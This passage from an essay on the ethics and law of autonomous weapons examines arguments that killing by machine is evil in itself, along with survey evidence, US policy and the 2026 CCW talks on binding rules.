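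These answers may be less contradictory than they look. The question described a defensive system, and Wallach is also more lenient about defence. "Enemy units" might suggest tanks to some people and soldiers to others, and some respondents may think that a commander who switches the system on is controlling it. The averages probably also understate the opposition a little, because people with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating for any of the six uses, mostly by choosing "cannot assess". In France, 28.5% chose "cannot assess" for all six.

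Still, the principle was fairly weakly linked to people's judgement of the weapon. Jungherr and colleagues found that principled opposition was linked to lower support for the autonomous defence system, with an effect of −0.17 on a common scale, while a belief that AI benefits society was linked to higher support, with an effect about four times as large (0.74). When the researchers combined all six uses, principled opposition made almost no difference.

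The survey also doesn't show why people object. Someone may call autonomous weapons morally unacceptable because they disrespect enemy soldiers, or because they might kill the wrong person or leave nobody to blame. Sparrow calls disrespect the most plausible interpretation of public hostility, but neither his evidence nor the new survey tests it against the other explanations.

It is also unclear whose attitudes should count. Taiwanese and Chinese respondents rated the autonomous system highest, although the researchers say comparisons between countries are only approximate. If convention determines what is disrespectful, killing by robot might be more disrespectful to a British soldier than to a Taiwanese one, or the disrespect might depend on the customs of the army that sent the robot. Sparrow's argument seems to need a convention that both sides share. The survey did not cover Ukraine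 or Russia, where soldiers already face autonomous drones.

Sparrow expects attitudes to change, though he doesn't claim to know how. As people get used to robots, killing by robot might come to seem ordinary, or people might feel more strongly that robots must never be allowed to kill people. He suspects the second. A few weeks before his 2016 interview, police had killed a man with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot, and he took the public's discomfort as a sign that people saw something wrong in the method itself. But a person was controlling that robot. If it caused the same discomfort as an autonomous weapon, the discomfort may be about robots in general rather than autonomous ones in particular.

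### Whether sparing civilians shows more respect

Even a firm convention against killing by machine might be a weak reason to avoid it. We show our fellow citizens some respect by avoiding things that revolt them. But the civilians near a battle deserve respect too, and their interest in staying alive surely outweighs the public's interest in not being revolted.

In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that there is no real difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept. They also suggest that respect can be a reason to use autonomous weapons. If an army could permissibly send soldiers but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

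Nagel's own essay partly supports them. He objected to armies that attack the enemy by killing its civilians, and an army that avoids civilian casualties altogether can't be guilty of that. Enemy soldiers could also be more confident that a more accurate machine would not kill them once they had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight.

Sparrow doubted that machines could grasp moral concepts. Jenkins and Purves reply that the programs AlphaGo and Watson beat human champions at Go and the quiz show Jeopardy! whether or not they understood what they were doing. They add that human soldiers may also have grounds to object to being sent to fight. Other philosophers have argued that societies exploit soldiers by handing them the moral burden of killing, and machines could relieve them of it.

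Sparrow replied in *Robots as “Evil Means”?*. According to Skerker and colleagues, he argues that it is a mistake to judge respect only by the civilians a weapon spares, because a weapon can be evil in itself by failing to acknowledge the humanity of the people it targets. He adds that anyone who would use any weapon if they expected a good result does not really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves.

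In the interview he makes the same point by imagining an army that could shorten a war by firebombing a kindergarten, so that the horrified enemy surrendered. He argues that we should refuse to do this even though it might save many lives, including those of enemy civilians. Otherwise, he says, "consequentialism plus science fiction" can justify anything, because a person who judges acts only by their results will accept any weapon that somebody imagines would have good results.

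Sparrow is right about the method of argument, but the example is of limited help with autonomous weapons. Bombing the kindergarten is wrong because the children have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, whereas the soldiers an autonomous weapon targets usually have. To class using the robot with bombing the children, Sparrow has to show that an enemy soldier has a comparable complaint.

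Skerker and colleagues are not convinced by Sparrow's argument, which draws on Nagel, that killing by machine disrespects its victims. Poison gas, napalm and starvation cause gratuitous suffering, so it makes sense to say, in Nagel's words, that they attack the man and not the soldier. An autonomous weapon need not cause such suffering. They also think Sparrow may have misread Nagel, who was concerned with how an attack treats its victim. An attack respects a person when it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and a sophisticated machine could select its targets on that basis.

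### What soldiers agree to

Skerker and colleagues nevertheless think Sparrow's argument has merit, and they try to supply the complaint it needs. They begin with the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to kill each other, whichever side has the just cause.

Ordinarily, everyone has a right not to be attacked. The authors suggest that soldiers give up part of this right when they enlist, much as a tourist gives up some of her freedom to the police of the country she is visiting because they could not otherwise protect the people who live there. A soldier permits enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war to attack him, and he gains permission to attack them. He does not give up his right to life altogether, so an ordinary civilian who shoots him still wrongs him.

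The argument against autonomous weapons then runs as follows:

1. A person can cede such a right only to someone capable of having duties.
2. To have duties, one must understand moral reasons, including the value of a human life.
3. A machine cannot understand the value of a life, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.
4. So soldiers have not given machines permission to kill them, and could not do so.
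5. An officer who has permission to attack cannot pass it on. A client lets her accountant see her financial records, but this doesn't entitle him to send them to another firm.
6. Therefore an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers violates their rights.

This argument is much closer to what Wallach needs than anything in his own writing. If it is right, nobody can be liable to death by a machine's decision, much as nobody can be liable to rape. Every human being the machine targets is an illegitimate target, however accurate the machine is. The argument does not apply to a cruise missile, because its target is chosen by an officer, who is capable of having duties. Unlike Sparrow's fallback, it does not depend on public opinion.

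But the argument has limited reach. A critic might say that a simple weapon is only a tool, so the officer does the killing. The authors accept this, which probably puts CAPTOR and Wallach's exploding Big Dog outside their argument. The critic might add that a weapon sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war must be a moral agent to whom soldiers could cede their rights. The authors reject this. Soldiers break the rules of war partly because they misjudge the facts, as when they mistake a camera for a gun, or because they are tired and react too slowly. A machine could do better than soldiers by avoiding these errors, without any moral understanding.

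Philosophers disagree about the moral equality of combatants. Revisionists hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill the soldiers defending against them. On that view, an aggressor is liable to attack because of what he is doing, not because he has made a bargain with his enemies, so it is much less clear why it should matter whether a human or a machine stops him. Skerker and colleagues don't try to refute the revisionists. They say they aim to explain why many people find autonomous weapons grotesque, and that people who believe in the moral equality of combatants will feel this whether or not the doctrine is true. One of the three authors doesn't find being killed by a robot more repellent than being killed by a terrorist.

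They also leave out conscripts. A volunteer may have accepted a bargain by enlisting, but a conscript has not obviously given anything up. If he has not, then human soldiers also wrong him when they shoot him, and the wrong is not special to killing by machine.

The most awkward consequence concerns human killers. The authors say that an army would wrong its enemies in the same way if it sent trained dogs, children or sociopaths who enjoy killing, because none of these can bear duties in the full sense. If two snipers each shoot an armed enemy in battle, and both obey every rule but one is a sociopath, then on this account only the sociopath's victim has his rights violated. Perhaps that is so, but it would still be strange to call the sociopath's shot evil in itself and class it with rape when the other sniper's identical shot was permissible.

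The argument may therefore show that killing by machine wrongs its victims without showing that the wrong is serious enough to support Wallach's case. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection outweighs the good that autonomous weapons might do, and they say explicitly that they have not argued that the weapons should never be used.

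## The presidential order and the campaign for a ban

Wallach wanted the United States to recognize his moral claim as law. In 2013 he asked President Barack Obama to sign an executive order declaring that any deliberate attack by a fully autonomous weapon violates the law of war. The order would state the American view that this principle "already exists in international law". Wallach predicted that NATO would "soon follow suit" and that other nations might then agree that machines can never make life-and-death decisions.

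The word "already" is useful in practice because, as The Fiscal Times explained, nobody has to draft a new provision if existing law is enough. It also fits Wallach's claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. A new treaty would make killing by machine a *malum prohibitum*, wrong because the treaty forbids it, but if the law has always forbidden it, then it was wrong before any new ban.

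But existing law supports only part of Wallach's argument. The rules of distinction and proportionality prohibit a weapon that cannot follow them, so a machine that could follow them would be lawful. A lawyer might challenge that machine under the Martens clause, which since 1899 has placed people in war under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon, and relying on it would make the law depend on public opinion, much as Sparrow's argument from convention does.

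Wallach was not sure of the legal point. In the same 2013 article he called for an open debate about whether existing law contains the prohibition, and said that states must make it explicit or write it into a treaty. By 2017, in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he claimed only that something like his principle was "arguably" implicit in the law. It is odd to ask a president to declare a question settled while also calling for a debate on it, although such declarations are one way that debates in international law get settled.

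The 2013 proposal had other problems. The order would also have covered nonlethal force, so a robot's use of tear gas on an enemy soldier without human approval would have counted as evil in itself. In 2017 Wallach applied the label only to machines that initiate lethal force. According to The Fiscal Times, the order would also have stressed that whoever designs a lethal robot is responsible for what it does. If a president can assign responsibility this way, it is less clear that nobody is responsible when a machine kills.

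### What an executive order can do

An executive order binds soldiers and officials because the president commands them. It can't override an act of Congress, and a later president can revoke it. If Wallach is right about the law, revoking his order would not make the attacks legal. Otherwise, the order is just a policy that lasts as long as presidents want it to.

The order could still matter abroad. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. A formal statement by the president that the law forbids autonomous attacks would be good evidence that one very powerful state believes this. Giving up the weapons as a matter of policy would be much weaker evidence, because it would imply that the state was free to keep them. For a customary rule to form, many other states would also have to believe that the law forbids such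 attacks, and act on that belief.

Two American precedents show the difference. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research on them to defence. He did this through a public announcement and an internal directive, not an executive order, and presented it as a decision about American policy. He gave as his reason the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". This is close to Wallach's argument from unpredictability, but it does not involve the claim that the weapons are evil in themselves.

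Gerald Ford's Executive Order 11850, of April 1975, is closer in form to what Wallach wanted. Ford renounced the first use in war of herbicides and riot-control agents such as tear gas, with exceptions for clearing vegetation around bases and for defensive uses that save lives. But he did so "as a matter of national policy", which protected the US government's position that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical warfare, did not cover these agents.

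Neither president said that the law already prohibited what he was giving up. Wallach's order would have been bolder, and a government might be wary of it because a declaration about existing law also applies to the past. The order might have implied that CAPTOR, the navy's torpedo mine, had been illegal from the start.

The precedents are more encouraging about what happens after a president issues an order. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, less than three years after Nixon's announcement. Ford's order has lasted, and the US Senate made keeping it a condition of approving the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It was therefore reasonable for Wallach to expect other countries to follow, but Nixon was giving up weapons of doubtful military value, and few generals would describe autonomous weapons that way.

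Wallach also had a tactical reason for starting in Washington. He told Yale Scientific that the United States was unlikely to join any campaign "unless it has an early say". He called his own proposal "small potatoes" compared with the international campaign.

### The Pentagon's directive

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, instead requires weapons to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

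People have often read more into the directive than it says. In 2016, according to The Fiscal Times, military leaders were saying that it forbade automating the decision to kill. The physicist Mark Gubrud replied that a directive is not a moratorium and that the Pentagon was still racing towards very autonomous weapons. The US government's later explanation supports Gubrud. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell points out in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that, according to the government, "human judgment" does not require manual control of the weapon, only "broader human involvement".

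Wallach read the directive as an attempt to head off outside regulation. He noted that it states eight times a concern to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or loss of control. He doubted that testing could achieve this, since the Pentagon had sent new drones to Iraq and Afghanistan before fully testing them. Even perfect American controls would not bind anyone else. He thought the directive should have imposed a five-year moratorium on deployment. The United States would have lost little by this, because nobody expected precise autonomous weapons within five years.

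The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the standard of appropriate human judgement. The directive's definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated.

American policy has moved away from Wallach's position. In June 2026 Donald Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous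 Warfare Command*). These moves show the risk in relying on presidents, who can use their authority to speed up autonomous weapons as easily as to restrain them, though they don't show that the United States has dropped human judgement as a standard.

### A principle first and definitions later

By 2017 the order had become one item in the ten-point plan in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Wallach had watched diplomats in Geneva argue without progress about what "autonomous" means. The British delegation reserved the word for machines with nearly human abilities, which would have left almost every real weapon outside a ban. Campaigners wanted the word to cover any machine that performs a task without immediate human intervention.

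Wallach proposed that states first agree on the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and leave the argument over marginal cases until later. To build support for a broad prohibition, he thought they should start with weapons that almost everyone would ban, such as an autonomous submarine able to launch nuclear missiles.

This is sensible diplomacy, since people agreed that torture was wrong long before lawyers had a good definition of it. But the principle does not settle much, because a general can accept that machines must never decide who dies and still say that his machine only carries out his decision.

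Wallach's second point addresses this problem by requiring designated military personnel to authorise, in real time, each killing and the destruction of any target that may contain both combatants and civilians. Giving the order in advance would not be enough, nor would watching the machine with a veto ready, which the US Air Force calls being "on the loop". He told his AAAS audience in 2016 that robots can respond in milliseconds, while a person needs about 250 milliseconds and often much longer.

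So the definitions don't really come later, because real-time approval is already a strict definition of meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how far a person must decide on or supervise an attack. This definition excludes what the leading military powers mean by control. It may also be too weak to secure what Wallach cares about. An operator who taps "approve" forty times an hour on targets picked by software satisfies the rule, but he may exercise less judgement than an officer who spends a day deciding where to place one autonomous torpedo.

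### A ban that inspectors cannot check

Wallach acknowledges that a ban would be difficult to enforce. He writes that lethal autonomy is a feature engineers can add to almost any weapon. A forbidden weapon may differ from a permitted one by only a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. Civilian technology will supply most of the parts. He expects states to violate a ban on autonomous weapons more often than they have violated the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

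If the evil lies in the way of killing and not in the hardware, a few lines of code can separate an acceptable weapon from an evil one. Inspectors can't detect that difference, just as they can't inspect an army for rape, a prohibition that is enforced by investigating afterwards. But rape leaves a victim or witnesses who may be able to say what happened, while a missile leaves the same crater whether or not someone approved the shot. Wallach also expects armies to hide their use of autonomy.

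Wallach argues that a ban works partly through stigma. Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons, but other states did not respond by adopting them, and their use was condemned even when it went unpunished. A ban on autonomous weapons would likewise mark their users as deserving condemnation and give other states grounds for sanctions. He also hopes it would slow an arms race and show that the laws of war still matter.

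Wallach's argument has considerable merit, but the comparison with chemical and biological weapons makes it look stronger than it is. Chemical weapons leave traces in soil and blood, so investigators can establish that someone used them. Wallach himself says that it is easy to prove the use of blinding lasers and anti-personnel weapons, but not the use of autonomy. Biological weapons are a closer match, because their treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. Wallach also says that Iraq's weapons helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. American inspectors later found that Iraq had abandoned its programmes years before 2003, so the stigma in that case was attached to weapons that no longer existed.

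It is also harder to stigmatize a weapon that has respectable uses. Wallach accepts that sending machines in place of soldiers saves the soldiers' lives, and that some people consider this morally obligatory. Calling the weapons evil in themselves is one way to counter this argument for using them. That may explain why the label appeals to campaigners, but it isn't evidence that the label is true.

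### Who took up the argument

*Banning Autonomous Killing*, a book chapter O'Connell finished in 2013, is the clearest documented case of another writer taking up Wallach's order. O'Connell quotes the order and proposes a treaty that would "say much the same". She argues that a human must make the decision to kill at or very near the time of impact. The required interval might be longer for a single enemy fighter than for a squadron of attack drones, and defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome could have more freedom.

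At the time, O'Connell did not agree with Wallach that existing law "already" prohibited autonomous weapons. She thought it supported a ban only by "inference and analogy" and called the core rule new. She hoped that negotiating a treaty would help create a customary rule even if the treaty itself failed.

Ten years later, O'Connell had adopted the stronger view. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she calls the weapons "inherently unlawful" and says they are already prohibited by natural law, moral principles that apply regardless of what governments agree to. In her view, a treaty would be useful mainly for teaching people what the law is. Her position is the closest in legal writing to Wallach's, although she relies on natural law and human dignity rather than the category of *mala in se*.

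Some of O'Connell's reasons depend on the technology, such as the claim that nobody can predict whom a learning system will attack. But she says that even if engineers solved this problem, the lack of a human conscience would still rule the weapons out. She holds that when even the most psychologically impaired person decides to kill, the decision respects the victim's dignity more than any mechanised killing does. She offers little argument for this view, and Skerker and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. On their account, a sociopath wrongs the enemy he shoots just as a machine does.

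Another difficulty with her legal claim is that she treats the relevant rules as peremptory, meaning that states cannot contract out of them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such. Because the United States and Russia oppose binding rules, a general ban on autonomous weapons would have difficulty meeting that test, even if the moral reasoning behind it is sound.

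The campaigning organisations make moral appeals that resemble Wallach's, but the resemblance doesn't show that they got them from him. Stop Killer Robots, which began in early 2013 as a coalition of 48 non-governmental organisations, campaigns against what it calls the "automation of killing and digital dehumanisation". After an earlier round of talks failed, its coordinator Richard Moyes called for a "moral and legal line" against the killing of people by machines, in a statement that Amnesty International published. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns. None of these appeals uses the words *mala in se*.

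In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes delegating life-and-death decisions to machines as an "ethical dilemma", a much weaker phrase than Wallach's "evil in itself".

Wallach used stronger language than Human Rights Watch but at first asked for less. In 2013 he described his principle as "something less than the absolute ban" that the group proposed. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the weapons, while Wallach wanted to forbid machines to make certain decisions and then discuss which weapons were actually making them.

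### Wallach's doubts in 2023

In February 2023 Wallach gave a keynote speech in The Hague at REAIM, a summit on responsible military AI that drew delegates from more than 60 countries. In the essay that followed, *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, Wallach (2023) argues that autonomous weapons are dangerous, but does not repeat the claim that they are evil in themselves. He says that as machines speed up combat, armies hand more decisions to machines to keep up, and the great powers slide back into the kind of deterrence that nearly led to automated nuclear retaliation in the Cold War.

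Wallach imagines a commander who sends an autonomous drone with a powerful warhead on a mission to save lives. The commander knows that the mission has an 87% chance of success, but not that there is also a 1% chance the drone will escalate the war. Wallach expects that nobody would hold the commander accountable for an escalation, because the commander could cite national security and the good odds. This concern about institutions excusing people differs from the earlier claim that a machine cannot bear responsibility.

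Wallach told the summit that meaningful human control of autonomous weapons "appears impossible" because systems that learn would need almost constant testing. He also wrote that there was "little confidence" that a ban would work, given the problems of compliance and verification, though he wanted standards and international governance. He may still have believed that the weapons are evil in themselves and chosen the argument most likely to persuade generals. But that moral thesis was supposed to hold even if the weapons turned out to be stable and controllable, while an argument from escalation would lose its force.

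### The November 2026 conference

When Wallach wrote in 2017, 19 states had called for a pre-emptive ban. Support for binding rules of some kind has since grown a great deal. The published counts differ because they measure different things:

- 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. A vote for a resolution commits a state to little.
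- 130 countries support a legally binding instrument by the campaign's overall count, and about a dozen oppose one, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.
- 98 states had backed such an instrument by the middle of the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters gave a figure of around 100 at the end.
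- More than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the existing draft, known as the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a majority. Its Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules.

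Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that American and Russian diplomats gradually weakened the proposal for a protocol over the week. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three they had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

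The other accounts agree on the outcome. States will try to produce the text by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and attributes the weakened result to Russia in particular. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

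The deal still made some progress. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, experts were to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", whereas now they are to work on the instrument itself. The conference's Swiss president called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Wallach appealed to existing law because he thought it already forbade autonomous weapons. In these talks, that appeal caused a problem he probably did not foresee, because a government that thinks existing law permits the weapons can make the same appeal to avoid new limits. According to Løvold, under one draft the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

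The CCW could not agree to ban land mines in the 1990s, so supporters of a ban left and wrote their own treaty, which 162 countries had joined by 2017. Wallach had thought that fear of another such failure would give campaigners some leverage. Some observers now suggest that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons also write their own treaty. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty and would be even less likely to join this one.

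### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC proposes to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking international humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. States could use the rest within limits on the kind of target and the area, duration and scale of the attack. UN human rights chief Volker Türk has proposed similar prohibitions, but his would cover weapons that target people "in practice" as well as by design.

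The ICRC would probably allow, under restrictions, a torpedo that waits in empty ocean for enemy warships, because it targets a ship, even though a hundred sailors may drown. Türk's wording might prohibit it, depending on whether attacking a crewed warship counts as targeting its crew. Wallach's declaration differs because, if killing by machine is evil in itself, the torpedo is forbidden whatever the limits on where or how long it operates.

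The Red Cross is stricter than Wallach, however, about an autonomous weapon that guards a refugee camp by shooting attackers. The ICRC would prohibit it because it targets people directly, while Wallach would probably make an exception. The ICRC can prohibit all such weapons without claiming that every killing by them is intrinsically wrong. A general rule against weapons that target people may be justified because armies would abuse exceptions, even if using one to guard a particular camp would not be wrong.
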